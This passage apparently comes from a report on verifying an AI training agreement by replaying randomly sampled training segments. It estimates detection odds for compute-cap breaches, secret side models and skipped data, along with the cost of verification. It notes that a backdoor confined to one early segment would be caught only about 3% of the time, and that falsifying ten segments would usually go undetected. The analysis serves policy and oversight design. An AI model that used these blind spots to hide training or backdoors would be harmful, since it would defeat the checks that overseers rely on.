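The same draws can serve both rules, so the verifier needs 299 draws, the larger number. If the tests work as intended, the verifier would miss a 10% breach of the compute cap less than once in 25,000 tries. It would also have at least a 95% chance of exposing a secret side model trained with 10^24 operations taken from the declared run, since freeing that much compute would require falsifying at least 100 segments.

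The test for skipped data may not work late in training, so the verifier replays all of the last 500 segments, which include the late data phase and the post-training. It makes the 299 draws from the other 9,500. These replays take 8% of the training compute, and the tests on every segment bring the total to 9.3%, plus the compute needed to replay any segments they flag. The total in chip time will be higher if much of the final phase is reinforcement learning. Cankaya expects that, to be politically and commercially acceptable, a verification system will have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, so this scheme would be near the upper limit.

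Under the agreement, the verifier would also have to confirm the starting weights, search the declared data for the banned subject, match the deployed model to the final checkpoint, and account for the country's chips, because replay cannot do any of these. The scheme would find a backdoor confined to one of the 9,500 earlier segments only about 3% of the time, which the negotiators can accept only because their agreement does not cover backdoors.

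The estimate of 15 billion tokens is the weakest part of the calculation. If a developer could make a model dangerous with 1.5 billion tokens, it would need to falsify only ten segments even with the limit on packing, and 299 draws would catch it 27% of the time. To get back to a 95% chance of catching it, the verifier would have to replay about a quarter of the main run.
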